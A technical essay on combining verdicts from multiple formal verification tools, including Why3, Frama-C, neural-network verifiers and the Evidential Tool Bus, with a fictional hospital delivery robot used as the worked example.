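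*Preserving User Proofs Across Specification Changes* (Bobot, Filliâtre and colleagues, 2013) gives the rule for combining the provers' answers. A goal counts as verified if at least one prover has returned "valid", or if a transformation has split it into smaller goals that are all verified. A file counts as verified if all its goals are. The paper's example is to prove that f(n) = n for every n ≥ 0, where f is an unknown function on the integers that satisfies f(n) ≥ 0 and f(f(n)) < f(n + 1) for every n ≥ 0. The proof used four lemmas and two inductions, and needed three automatic provers to cover all the goals.

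If a platform needs only one "valid" answer to count a goal as verified, it will do so even when another prover has returned "invalid". Adding a prover can therefore only increase the number of verified goals, including false ones. An engineer who wants a second opinion has to ask for two "valid" answers and compare them.

Why3 also records every proof attempt, with the prover's version, options and time limit. When the nurses change their rule, many goals change slightly. Why3 pairs old goals with new ones by comparing short strings that summarise their form, then tries the old proof steps on the new goals. The pairing can be wrong, but this only wastes time, because a prover still has to prove the new goal.

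### When provers accept different fragments

CAISAR applies the same design to machine-learning models. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues built it on Why3 and connected it to nine verification tools, some specialised in neural networks and others general solvers such as Z3 (*The CAISAR Platform*, 2025).

Many neural-network verifiers read a format called VNN-LIB. In the version that CAISAR targets, a specification can bound the inputs and outputs of one network and compare its outputs, but can't refer to two networks or do arithmetic on an input. CAISAR works around these limits by moving part of the specification into the network, which is stored as a graph of operations. Verifiers support many more operations in that graph than in specifications.

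Suppose the hospital replaces the robot's obstacle detector with a compressed version and requires the two networks' scores to differ by at most 0.125. CAISAR can build one larger network that contains both and subtracts one score from the other. VNN-LIB can then express the requirement, because it only has to bound a single output between −0.125 and 0.125. This may not make the requirement any easier to prove. When Alberti and colleagues tried a specification of this form, every prover ran out of time.

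The same technique helps with units. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a standard test case. One of its properties says that if another aircraft is distant and slow, one output score is at most 1500. The networks use rescaled numbers, so 1500 becomes about 3.99. Verification teams usually write the rescaled numbers in the specification, so a mistake in the conversion changes the property. In CAISAR, the user writes 1500 along with the conversion formula, and CAISAR adds the conversion to the network.

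Some provers do much worse when the rescaling of values is built into the network. On ten ACAS Xu properties, PyRAT answered six when the values were already rescaled, but only two when the network included the conversion. Marabou answered none in the second setup because it doesn't support an operation that CAISAR needs for joining inputs. nnenum crashed on three because of a known bug in the code that reads network files. CAISAR also can't handle most questions that alternate "for every" and "there exists", such as whether for every position of a visitor there is a speed that avoids a collision.

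### Merging answers that rest on different assumptions

In Why3, a prover's "valid" needs no further support. Other analysers return conditional answers, in which one property is true provided that others are. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, has a method for merging such answers. Correnson and Signoles (2012) describe this method and prove it correct in *Combining Analyses for C Program Verification*.

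In one Frama-C example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to 10 to get n = 55, then fills the first n places of a 100-place array with results from an outside function f, each of which is supposed to have a property P. An analyser called Value, which tracks the possible values of each variable, finds that n is 55, rules out illegal memory accesses and proves that the loop counter i stays between 0 and n. It can't prove that every filled place has property P. Another analyser, Wp, proves this on the assumption that i stays between 0 and n, but can't prove the assumption itself because it has no information that n is non-negative when the loop begins. Together they prove everything except that f's results have property P, which Frama-C marks as admitted so that somebody reviews it by other means.

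For each answer, Frama-C records the analyser and its settings, the property, a status of "true", "false" or "don't know", and the hypotheses the analyser used.

Correnson and Signoles define these conditional answers precisely with a blocking semantics, in which each property is a checkpoint and the program stops at the first one that fails. A property is "true under hypotheses H" if, on every run that reaches its checkpoint, it holds there whenever the hypotheses in H held at all their earlier checkpoints.

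Any property with such an answer is therefore valid in the blocking program. If the hypotheses held earlier, the analyser's proof applies. If one of them failed, the program stopped before reaching the checkpoint, so it couldn't violate the property there. The conclusion holds whatever the hypotheses were, even if the analyser omitted some from its list.

But real programs keep running after a hypothesis fails. If a property early in the program were false, everything after it would be valid in the blocking sense, even though the actual robot would keep driving. The blocking program and the real one behave alike only if every property is valid, so an engineer can rely on a merged result for the real program only when no property is still open. The list of hypotheses shows which properties are still open.

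*The algorithm.* To find the merged status of a property, Frama-C

1. takes the most informative answer that any analyser gave;
2. works out the merged status of that answer's hypotheses, in the same way;
3. combines the two according to the table below;
4. reports "inconsistent" if it can derive both "valid" and "invalid".

| Status of the hypotheses | Analyser: true | Analyser: don't know | Analyser: false |
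|---|---|---|---|
| All valid | Valid | Unknown | Invalid |
| Some unknown, none invalid | Locally valid | Unknown | Locally invalid |
| Some invalid | Valid but irrelevant | Unknown but irrelevant | Invalid but unreachable |

In the last column, the method allows only the hypothesis that some run reaches the checkpoint. Step 4 improves on Why3's rule because it exposes a contradiction between two analysers instead of counting it as a success. When several analysers give the same answer under different hypotheses, the algorithm uses the set of hypotheses with the best status.

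### Two analysers that rely on each other

Step 2 could go round in circles. Suppose the robot's program starts with a speed of v = 1 m/s and repeats four actions every second:

1. checkpoint A: v ≤ 1.5;
2. set the safety distance d to 2v;
3. checkpoint B: d ≤ 3;
4. set the speed v to d/2.

One analyser proves A with B as its hypothesis, since a distance of at most 3 gives a speed of at most 1.5. The other proves B with A as its hypothesis. To settle A, the algorithm looks up B, which depends on A. Because the algorithm skips any hypothesis it has already visited on the current path, B has no open hypotheses left, so B is valid, and therefore A is too.

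The skipping is justified because each proof relies only on earlier checkpoints. A in second 5 depends on B in second 4, which depends on A in second 4, and so on back to A in second 1, where v is 1. If any checkpoint failed, there would be a first failure. All the checkpoints before it would have held, and one of the two proofs shows that it can't fail in that case. If the program began with v = 9 instead, the first analyser couldn't correctly return "true" for A, because A in second 1 has no earlier B to rely on.

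Two teams can easily get this wrong by hand. Just after action 2, d equals 2v, so "v ≤ 1.5 if d ≤ 3" and "d ≤ 3 if v ≤ 1.5" are both correct, but they are also correct when v is 9 and d is 18. If each team reports its bound as proved, subject to the other's, the combined results establish neither bound. Teams that exchange hypotheses therefore have to write down each hypothesis and the moments at which it must hold.

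Correnson and Signoles report a successful use of the method on 50,000 lines of code representative of nuclear power plant safety software. It assumes that the analysers are correct. Like the conjunction rule, it suits the nurses and the engineer but not the insurer, because the table has no entry for a hypothesis that fails on 0.4% of trips.

### Shared models and witnesses

These platforms start from one source, whereas the hospital's parties hired separate teams. The insurer's team might use Storm and the manager's team the Modest toolset, each with its own model. JANI, a format that Budde, Dehnert and colleagues proposed in 2017, lets both tools read the same file. It describes a system as a network of communicating automata, and models in other languages, including PRISM's, can be converted to it. If both teams use one file, they can't disagree about whether a step lasts 1 s or 0.1 s,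 and they need to argue only once that the model is an abstraction of the real system. If the file has the wrong collision rate, however, both tools will use that rate, so their agreement won't reveal the error.

MoXI, which Rozier, Dureja and colleagues introduced in 2024, plays a similar role for tools that check all runs of hardware or software. It extends the standard input language of SMT solvers with states and transitions. Its tool suite can translate a model from NuSMV's language into MoXI, and then into Btor2, a format for hardware model checkers. Btor2 represents each number with a fixed number of bits, so it can't represent unbounded integers or real numbers exactly. This limitation affects the engineer's speeds but not the nurses' labels. A later tool, MoXIchecker, skips the translation to Btor2 and checks MoXI models directly with SMT solvers.

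Software verifiers can also exchange evidence for their answers in files called *witnesses*, which other tools can read. If a verifier finds a bug, the witness describes a path to it, and a second tool tries to follow that path. If the verifier finds the program correct, the witness contains invariants, which are conditions that hold whenever the program reaches a given point, such as r ≤ g for the nurses' rule. The second tool proves each invariant again, which is usually easier than finding it. In SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, a reported bug earns points only if a separate tool confirms the witness. A verifier loses 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm.

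In conditional model checking, which Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues proposed in 2012, a verifier that runs out of time outputs a condition describing which part of the program's behaviour it has covered. If it has covered all trips that don't use the lift, a second verifier needs to examine only trips that do. Rajhans and Krogh describe the same splitting by cases. Researchers call this exchange of partial results cooperative verification.

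### The same question twice, or different questions

A second prover adds confidence when it answers the same question as another prover. If each prover is wrong on one question in 500 and their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same question only once in 250,000. Provers that answer different questions add coverage, but their risks of error add up, as they do for the insurer's and the manager's statistical verdicts.

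Combining answers to different questions also requires the conjunction rule. When Why3 splits a goal, its transformation is supposed to guarantee that the parts together imply the goal, since it derived them from that goal. Nobody derived the nurses' rule and the engineer's limit from a common source, so the hospital has to prove the conjunction rule's premises separately.

The figure of 250,000 is optimistic because provers often share code, input files or a translator. How much a second prover helps therefore depends on where the errors come from.

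### Measured faults, and which of them a second prover would catch

Fuzzing, which means testing a program on large numbers of generated inputs, has found many bugs in SMT solvers. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su replaced operators in existing formulas, for example "≤" with "<", and gave each result to both Z3 and another solver, CVC4. In a year they found 819 confirmed bugs, 184 of them soundness bugs, where a solver gives a wrong answer. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), the same researchers merged pairs of formulas in a way that fixed the correct answer in advance, so they didn't need a second solver. They found another 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of them soundness bugs. Developers have fixed most of these bugs, and the numbers don't show how often an ordinary user would meet one.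 For Why3, only a wrong "unsat" is dangerous, because a wrong "sat" just leaves a true goal unproved.

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule that gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Usually nobody knows the correct answer beforehand, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it.

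On six of the benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and an image-classification set, an early prototype called Agate gave 90 wrong answers. The other 12 tools together gave 7 wrong answers and 3,758 that counted as correct, or roughly one error in 540 answers. Some of the 3,758 may also be wrong. On one benchmark, a tool called SobolBox received credit for proving nine properties, one more than any other tool, but also gave two wrong answers. If no other tool could decide the ninth property, nothing in the competition could have contradicted that proof.

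*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this blind spot with 26 small networks trained to contain 206 violations that standard search methods don't find. Any tool that claims to prove one of these cases is wrong. The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 such false claims. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made 10 each with one search strategy, and 7 and 4 respectively with another. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none, but neither could read the networks that accounted for 19 of the older Marabou's errors.

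α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have matching figures because both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which handled averaging windows as if they always moved by exactly their own width. In some of the planted networks the window moves by a different distance, and the library produced wrong bounds without a warning. An engineer who used one tool to confirm the other would have got two matching false proofs. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

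*Translators and parsers.* On four of the ten ACAS Xu properties, maraboupy, the Python interface to Marabou, reported violations that shouldn't exist. Marabou itself proved one of these properties. Alberti and colleagues suspect a precision mismatch in that case, because CAISAR writes numbers in double precision while the networks use single precision. False violations are fairly harmless, since running the network on the reported input exposes them.

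Running the input can still leave borderline cases. Suppose one tool proves that an output never reaches 1.5, while another returns an input for which the output is 1.49995. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance, so both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a violation that holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a proof.

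Ladner and colleagues also note that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. This should remove many disagreements, but a bug in a shared parser could now affect several tools in the same way. I think the risk is worth taking, because developers can test one parser much more thoroughly than a dozen.

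The same risk exists in Why3. An example in its *Technical Informations* shows how a user can add a short file that maps two functions, for the low and high bytes of a 16-bit number, to operations built into the provers. The example uses this file for both Z3 and CVC4. If the user swapped the two mappings, both provers would give the same answer about the wrong byte.

| Fault | Measured size | Would a second prover catch it? |
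|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from an SMT solver | 184 soundness bugs in a year of fuzzing | Usually; comparing two solvers is how the researchers found them |
| Wrong answer in VNN-COMP 2026, without Agate | 7, against 3,758 counted as correct | Yes, if it decides the same case correctly |
| False proof of a planted case | Up to 29 of 206 for one tool | Only if it finds the hidden violation |
| Bug in a library that two verifiers share | 10 false proofs from each | No, if the second prover uses the same library |
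| False violation through an interface | 4 of 10 properties | Yes, and so would running the network |
| Wrong entry in a shared driver file | Not measured | No |
| Wrong requirement or wrong model | Not measured | No |

For the hospital, the choice of second prover therefore matters more than the number of provers. The second prover should share as little code as possible with the first, and ideally a different person should write its translation. Alberti and colleagues compared two tools with separate origins on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. PyRAT, run through CAISAR, agreed with the specialised tool SAVer on all ten cases but took 350 to 550 times as long.

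The engineer can also plant false goals, as Zhou and colleagues did with their networks. One such goal is "if r ≤ g, then r ≤ g − 1", which fails when r equals g. If any prover on the platform returns "valid" for it, the prover, its driver or the pattern that interprets its answer is faulty. A planted goal tests only the symbols it contains, so each function a user maps by hand needs its own false goal.

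## Combining results through claims, rules and safety arguments

The hospital's four teams have verdicts from four tools that never shared a source file. The hospital can combine these verdicts without translating the formulas by recording each one as a claim, such as "NuSMV found that this model satisfies this formula", and writing rules for which claims together justify a claim about the robot. The rules refer to models and formulas only by name, so adding a tool that uses another logic requires a new kind of claim but no translation.

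Engineers of aircraft, cars and medical devices already organise safety evidence roughly this way, in a document called an assurance case or safety case. It starts from a broad claim, for example that the robot is safe enough for these wards, and splits it into narrower claims until each is supported by evidence such as a proof, a test report or a signed review.

### A bus for tools and their evidence

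In *An Evidential Tool Bus* (2005), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, proposed software that assembles such evidence automatically. He wanted an architecture that treats a theorem prover as one component among equals and would still work with the tools of 10 or 15 years later.

The basic unit is a judgment. Rushby (2006), in *Harnessing Disruptive Innovation in Formal Verification*, writes it as

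T ⊢ E : A

which means that tool T provides evidence E for assertion A. An assertion can contain a blank. If someone posts "?m is an abstraction of state machine M", any tool on the bus that can build such an abstraction may do so and fill in the blank. The evidence can take any form, including a proof that an independent program can check, the agreement of two solvers, or test results. Rushby's 2005 list even includes a user's "Because I say so".

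In the original proposal, all the tools shared one very expressive logic, and each tool worked in a fragment of it. The system SRI had built by 2012 was more permissive. Rushby (2012), in *HACMS Ground Team Integration*, lists "No mandated logic, format, methodology" among its features. This made tools easy to attach, typically with a wrapper of a dozen lines of Python, but it also meant the bus could not compare what two formulas mean.

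The 2012 system has four main parts:

- *Claims.* A claim is a name with arguments. For example, YicesCheck(Fmla, "satisfiable") records that the solver Yices found values that make a formula true. With a variable in place of "satisfiable", the same expression is a query.
- *Tools.* Some names belong to tools. A query with such a name runs the tool, and its wrapper turns the output into a claim.
- *Rules.* Other names have definitions in a variant of Datalog, a language of if-then rules designed for querying databases.
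- *Records.* The system keeps every claim in a table, from which engineers can later extract an assurance case. It identifies each file by its name and a hash, a short code computed from the contents.

The hashes prevent the common mistake of combining results about different versions of a model. If two teams check different versions under the same file name, the hashes differ, so a rule that requires both claims to be about the same file will not apply.

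Rules can also state how many provers must agree. Rushby describes an exploration workflow that runs many solvers and takes the first answer, and a certification workflow that requires all of them to agree. The hospital could therefore write its demand for a second opinion into the rules.

### One conclusion from three tools

The nurses' rule must hold at every instant, but NuSMV examines the robot only once per step. The earlier repair was to count the robot as "in the room" whenever it is within 0.75 m of it, which is sound if the speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s and the steps last one second. One Datalog rule can express that argument:

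```
safe(R) :- abstracts(C, R), abstracts(N, R),
           max_speed(C, V), clear(N, H, D),
           covers(V, H, D).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". Capital letters are variables, and each has the same value throughout the rule.

| Claim | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| abstracts(C, R) | Model C accounts for every run of robot R | A safety engineer's signature |
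| max_speed(C, V) | In model C, the speed never exceeds V m/s | CORA |
| clear(N, H, D) | At every step of H seconds in model N, the robot is more than D metres from the room unless the light is at least H/2 seconds away from being red | NuSMV |
| covers(V, H, D) | V × H/2 ≤ D | Z3 |
| safe(R) | Robot R is never in the isolation room under a red light, at any instant | The rule |

A query for safe(robot) sets off the following steps:

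1. The engine finds two signed claims, which state that the speed model and the ward model are abstractions of the robot.
2. CORA analyses the speed model, and its wrapper returns a limit of 1.5 m/s.
3. NuSMV checks the ward model, and its wrapper returns a step of 1 s and a margin of 0.75 m.
4. Z3 confirms that 1.5 × 1/2 ≤ 0.75.
5. All the conditions now hold, so the engine adds safe(robot) to the table, with links to the five claims behind it.

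The rule is sound for the same reason as the earlier repair. Every instant is at most H/2 seconds from the nearest step, and the robot travels at most V × H/2 metres in that time. The last condition ensures that this distance is within D.

### The same rule with a condition missing

Suppose an engineer tidies the rule and leaves out covers(V, H, D). The results don't change at first, because the values still satisfy that condition. A year later, the ward has grown and NuSMV takes too long, so a modeller doubles the step to 2 s but keeps the margin at 0.75 m. The file's hash changes, so the tools run again, and NuSMV's wrapper returns clear(N, 2, 0.75). The engine still derives safe(robot), because the rule no longer checks whether the margin is large enough for the step.

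Now suppose the robot sometimes starts to enter the room under a red light, detects a person in the doorway and backs out. At one step it is 0.8 m outside the room. It rolls about 14 cm into the room, reverses, and is 0.8 m outside again at the next step. With a top speed of 1.5 m/s and an acceleration of at most 2 m/s², this is possible within 2 s, and the robot spends about 0.7 s inside. CORA and NuSMV are both right about their models, the signers are honest, and every step of the derivation follows from the rule, but the conclusion is false. Nothing in the table of claims looks unusual. The full rule would have required Z3 to confirm that 1.5 × 2/2 ≤ 0.75, which is false, so the derivation would have stopped there.

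Checking the derivation by machine doesn't help with this. Researchers have built a Datalog proof checker in Lean and proved it correct, so it can confirm the output of fast, unverified Datalog engines. But it only checks that a conclusion follows from the given rules and facts. It would also accept the derivation from the shortened rule, and for the hospital it would treat the tools' claims as given facts.

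Rushby raised the problem himself. His slides give three example rules for verifying a system through an abstraction, followed by the question "How do we know this is sound?" As printed, one of the rules is that if B is a conservative abstraction of B, then verifying B verifies A. The second B should clearly be A. Taken literally, the rule would let a proof about any model verify any other system, since every model is an abstraction of itself. Standard Datalog would reject it, because every variable in a conclusion must also appear in a condition. But adding a harmless condition, such as that A is a readable file, would get it accepted.

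### Assurance work with the second version

SRI and the German research institute fortiss later built a second version, ETB2. According to fortiss' *Evidential Tool Bus*, ETB2 expresses the rules of a safety argument in Cyberlogic and runs them on several parties' computers. *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023) describes this logic, which extends first-order logic with statements like "this party attests that…" and can express trust, delegation and revocation. The hospital's insurer could then accept collision figures only from laboratories it has approved, and later withdraw an approval. Attestations are useful partly because sending complete proofs between parties usually doesn't scale to large distributed systems.

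*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) applies ETB2 to a system that parks a car without a driver. The system's main safety requirement is that the car must not collide with pedestrians unless its speed is zero. The top rule has three main conditions, one each for the requirements, the components and the whole system.

The rule for the whole system shows how easily a condition can be left out. One of its conditions calls OpenSBT, a tool that searches a simulator for scenarios in which the car fails and returns those scenarios with recordings of them. As printed, the rule requires only that OpenSBT return these files, not that the list of failures be empty, and the printed wrapper adds its claim to the table whether or not there are failures. The engine could therefore derive that the system is safe while the attached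 evidence consists of simulated collisions. The code is a demonstration, and a reviewer who opened the files would notice the problem, but an automatic safety result is of little use if someone has to read the evidence to find out that it contradicts the result.

The clearest benefit in the study is easier maintenance. If the requirements change, ETB2 identifies which goals this affects before running anything. It always reruns the four directly affected goals. Five others depend on those results, and ETB2 reruns them only if the results differ from before. This suits systems with learned components, which developers retrain often. Sorokin and colleagues give no figures for the time saved.

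They acknowledge two limits. People have to write and validate the rules by hand, which is manageable for simple cases but harder for a complete assurance case. They also didn't establish how much confidence each claim deserves, such as how likely it is that OpenSBT missed a failing scenario. They suggest adding a confidence score as an extra argument of a claim. The rules would then have to add up the risks of error, because a rule that copied the lower of two scores could overstate confidence in the conclusion.

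Aviation researchers have also used ETB2. *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on an industrial workflow with several tools. The researchers generated the evidence with a method from the project that *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes. With this method, developers produce evidence while they design the software rather than afterwards. A separate database, RACK, organises the evidence for the tools that build the assurance case.

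### The inspection rover

Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, combined several formal tools without an engine to run the rules. People wrote and reviewed the argument. Their case study is the navigation system of an imaginary rover that explores a square grid indoors. The rover has to visit every unusually hot location, avoid obstacles and recharge when necessary.

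Their safety expert began with a list of 25 hazards, from which the team derived three system-level requirements: the rover must not run out of battery (R1), must not hit an obstacle (R2), and must visit every reachable hot point (R3). They divided these into more detailed requirements for the components, making 28 in all.

| Tool | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FRET | Formalised the requirements | All 28, but 7 needed first-order temporal logic, which FRET lacked, so the team used placeholders for "for all" |
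| CoCoSim with the model checker Kind 2 | Checked whether the components' requirements imply the system's | R1 in under 20 seconds; R3 in minutes on a 3×3 grid and hours on 4×4, but not on larger grids |
| Kind 2 alone | Checked the component that chooses the next goal | Most properties in under a second, some only on grids up to 4×4 |
| Event-B, a method based on set theory and stepwise refinement | Proved properties of the component that plans routes | Six requirements, with mostly automatic proofs |
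| AdvoCATE, NASA's assurance case tool | Held the hazards, the requirements and the argument | An interim safety case |

Kind 2 scaled poorly because the number of states grows quickly with the grid, and runs on larger grids hadn't finished after several days. Event-B proves statements about sets instead of listing states, so grid size didn't limit it in the same way. The paper's introduction reports that Kind 2 timed out on certain properties that Event-B verified, but the detailed results don't compare the tools on the same property. Kind 2 had difficulty with R3 and with the requirement that the next goal is the hottest unvisited point. The Event-B proofs cover other requirements, such as that no planned route contains an obstacle and that the planner chooses the shortest route. The study therefore shows that the tools complement each other, but not that Event-B would have succeeded where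 Kind 2 failed.

The tools together could not establish R2, that the rover never hits anything. The Event-B proof covers the planned routes, but CoCoSim had no model of the vision component that detects obstacles. If a premise of a theorem fails, the theorem no longer establishes its conclusion, but an assurance case can still record the partial result and the gap. AdvoCATE's diagrams have a symbol for parts of the argument that still lack support.

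*The joints between tools.* For each requirement that CoCoSim verified, the argument has four supporting claims:

- The formula matches the requirement in ordinary English.
- CoCoSim's results are trustworthy, including its translation from the engineering tool Simulink into Kind 2's input language.
- The versions of the design in the different tools are consistent.
- The verification result itself is valid.

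Where no automatic check existed, the team reviewed the consistency of the designs by hand, including whether the design in AdvoCATE matched the Simulink, Kind 2 and Event-B models. They also reviewed by hand whether FRET's sentences matched the original requirements. For example, one requirement is that the rover selects the charging station "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". In FRET's version, the condition applies only at the moment when the flag changes from false to true, so the formula would still hold if the flag stayed true and the rover picked another goal a step later. A reviewer has to decide whether the requirement allows this.

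Because Event-B has no temporal logic, the team also had to write the Event-B conditions by hand, using FRET's sentences as a guide.

### Why choose an argument over a translation

Bourbouh and colleagues chose the assurance case because, they argue, translations between formal languages can be difficult or impossible to get right, and a translation that supports a safety claim needs evidence of its own. Their assurance case could link models in languages for which no translation exists.

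Cost also favours claims and rules. *Evidential and Continuous Integration of Software Verification Tools* puts the cost of certification evidence under the aviation standard DO-178C at $50 to $100 per executable line of code, or $2.5 million to $5 million for a 50,000-line program. An organisation that has paid for such evidence will not want to redo it in a new logic, but it will want to change tools during the life of the product. Rushby gives the example of an aircraft maker that revisits a modified design after 50 years.

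An assurance case can also include evidence that no formal tool can produce. The rover's safety depends on the accuracy of its position estimate, which the team could not verify formally and proposed to test physically. The hospital's case could include the 299 clean trips and a technician's report on the brakes alongside the proofs, as long as the argument links each one to the claim it supports.

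The main objection is that people review the steps between logics but do not prove them. The mismatches about time and probability arise in these steps, and reviewers can easily miss them, since Greenman and colleagues found in surveys that even researchers often misread formulas. Bourbouh and colleagues acknowledge that their integration was largely ad hoc and took close cooperation between assurance and verification experts.

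Part of the reply is that the conjunction rule and proof assistants also depend on human judgment, and an argument with explicit claims at least records who vouched for what. This is a fair reply for the link between a model and the hospital, but a weak one for links between two formal languages, because mathematics can settle whether those hold.

Proving the rules is better. The soundness argument for safe(R) takes a few lines, and a team could check it once in Isabelle or Lean and reuse the rule for every robot. Only the signed claims that the models are abstractions would then depend on review. Isabelle/SACM brings the whole assurance case into the proof assistant. But as Bourbouh and colleagues point out, this requires defining each formal result in one common semantics, which is the work that combining results through claims was meant to avoid. A project could formalize only the rules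 that connect different logics, and leave claims such as "the technician tested the brakes" informal.

In *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Shankar also favours designs that make the argument easy to criticise. He calls an argument "efficient" if any flaws in it are easy to identify. His example is a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A hot-air duct ran dangerously close to a fuel tank. An efficient argument would have included the claim that fuel and ignition sources never interact outside the combustion chamber, which a reviewer could have checked against the aircraft's layout.

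Engineers can test rules as well as review them, just as they test provers with planted false goals. For the hospital, someone would write claims describing a robot known to be unsafe, such as one with 2-second steps and a 0.75 m margin, and run the rules on them. If the engine derives safe(robot), a condition is missing from the rules. A test like this takes a few minutes to write and would have caught both the shortened rule and the parking rule that accepts a list of collisions, but only if someone had thought of those failures beforehand.

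## A combined guarantee worked through for one robot

The hospital's four teams have finished their checks, and the hospital wants one statement about its delivery robot that all four can sign. The robot and all its figures are fictional. Unlike in the earlier examples, the robot has no timer that ends a trip after 600 seconds. It keeps going until it delivers, so the manager's requirement becomes R≤300 [F delivered].

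### The record of each verdict

For each verdict, the teams record the policy version they checked, the model they used, how that model relates to the reference model, what they assumed and how strong the answer is.

| Entry | Nurses | Insurer | Engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The robot is never in the isolation room under a red light | The probability of a collision within 600 s is 0.0072 | The speed is at most 1.48 m/s from 0 to 600 s | The mean time to delivery is 270 s, and delivery has probability 1 |
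| Policy | Version 7 | Version 7 | Version 7 | Version 7 |
| Model | Finite model of the ward, 1 s steps | Markov chain, 1 s steps | Model of the drive, sampled every 0.1 s | Markov chain, 1 s steps, reward of 1 per step |
| Link to the reference model | Accounts for every run, with widened labels | Collision rates are at least as high | Accounts for every speed curve at the sampled moments | Trips take at least as long on average |
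| Assumptions | Top speed at most 1.5 m/s; the robot can leave the room within 12 s | Top speed at most 1.5 m/s; brakes reach 2 m/s²; people step out no more often than in the chain | Speed changes by at most 2 m/s² | Doors open with probability at least 0.9 per try; the robot averages at least 1 m/s in corridors |
| Strength | Proof over all runs | Upper bound on a probability | Proof over all runs | Expectation, plus a probability of 1 |

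The engineer's 1.48 m/s is the highest sample, 1.38 m/s, plus the sampling margin. The manager's mean is finite under PRISM's convention only because delivery has probability 1.

The assumptions need their own row because a verdict applies to the hospital only if they hold. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees*, call a property of a model an abstract guarantee and a property of the real system in its surroundings an operational guarantee. Assumptions connect the two. The researchers extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems and labelled each by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, while sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5%, although safety often depends on what a system can detect. Page limits may explain why papers left out some assumptions.

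Li and colleagues also recommend stating the starting conditions and testing how sensitive a guarantee is to its assumptions. In all four models, the robot starts at rest in the pharmacy, so the combined claim doesn't cover a trip that starts on a ward.

Brakes that deliver between 2 and 2.4 m/s² satisfy both the insurer and the engineer. The insurer needs at least 2 m/s², while the engineer's margin was calculated for speed changes no faster than 2 m/s², so the two original requirements are both met only at exactly 2 m/s². However, the engineer's requirement can be relaxed to 2.4 m/s². The sampling margin is then 0.12 m/s and the bound is 1.5 m/s, which is still within the limit.

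The nurses' and the insurer's entries also depend on the engineer's verdict for the top speed they assume. That verdict covers the first 600 seconds, but a trip can now last longer. The nurses' model checker examined every reachable state, but its widened labels rely on the speed limit, so their rule is supported at every instant only for the first 600 seconds. To extend that support, the engineer would have to prove the speed limit without an end time.

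### What the verdicts imply together

All four parties get what they asked for: no run breaks the nurses' rule or the speed limit in the first 600 seconds, 0.0072 is below the insurer's 0.01, and 270 is below the manager's 300. The hospital can also work out how likely a trip is to satisfy several conditions at once:

1. The nurses' and the engineer's verdicts are proofs over all runs, so the conjunction rule joins them. Every run of the reference model obeys both rules for the first 600 seconds.
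2. The insurer's chain has collision rates at least as high as those of the reference model. Runs with a collision in the first 600 seconds therefore have a total probability of at most 0.0072 in the reference model.
3. A run that breaks any of the three conditions must be one with a collision. The probability that a run obeys the nurses and the engineer and has no collision within 600 seconds is therefore at least 1 − 0.0072 = 0.9928.

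The two proved properties add nothing to this sum because they hold on every run. If the engineer had shown only that the speed limit holds with probability 0.999, the result would fall to 0.9918, because the two failure probabilities add in the worst case.

The figure applies to one trip. At 50 trips a day, it allows an average of 0.36 trips with a collision per day, or about one every three days. The insurer may have agreed to 0.01 without working this out.

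The collision rates probably come from records of how often people step in front of robots, which adds a second uncertainty. Li and colleagues recommend stating both the chance that a trip goes wrong and the chance that the data were misleading. If the insurer's team chose rates that are, with 95% confidence, at least as high as the true ones, the claim becomes "with 95% confidence, the probability is at least 0.9928".

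Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue against combining proofs, statistics and field observations into one safety score, because they differ fundamentally in strength. The hospital can instead state that the nurses' rule and the speed limit hold on every run for 600 seconds, that the probability of a collision in that time is at most 0.0072, and that the mean delivery time is at most 270 seconds.

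### How little the average adds

Suppose a ward asks for the probability that a trip delivers in under 600 seconds without a collision. The manager's average supports only a weak answer. Every trip of 600 seconds or more contributes at least 600 to the average, and no trip contributes less than 0, so

270 ≥ 600 × P(trip takes 600 s or more).

By Markov's inequality, the probability of such a trip is at most 270/600 = 0.45. Subtracting this and the collision risk from 1 gives a joint probability of at least 1 − 0.45 − 0.0072 = 0.5428.

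Multiplying 0.55 by 0.9928 would give 0.5460, but that assumes slow trips and collisions are independent. A crowded corridor could easily cause both. The sum holds however the two are related.

The hospital can improve the bound a little with facts it already has. If the nearest ward is 90 m away and the robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s, no delivery takes less than 60 seconds. Applying the same argument to the time above 60 seconds gives (270 − 60)/(600 − 60), or about 0.389, which raises the lower bound on the joint probability to 0.6039. Knowing how much trip times vary would help more. If their standard deviation is 90 seconds, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a trip of 600 seconds or more to 0.0692, and the joint probability is then at least 0.9236.

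The manager can repair the gap directly by adding a requirement about single trips:

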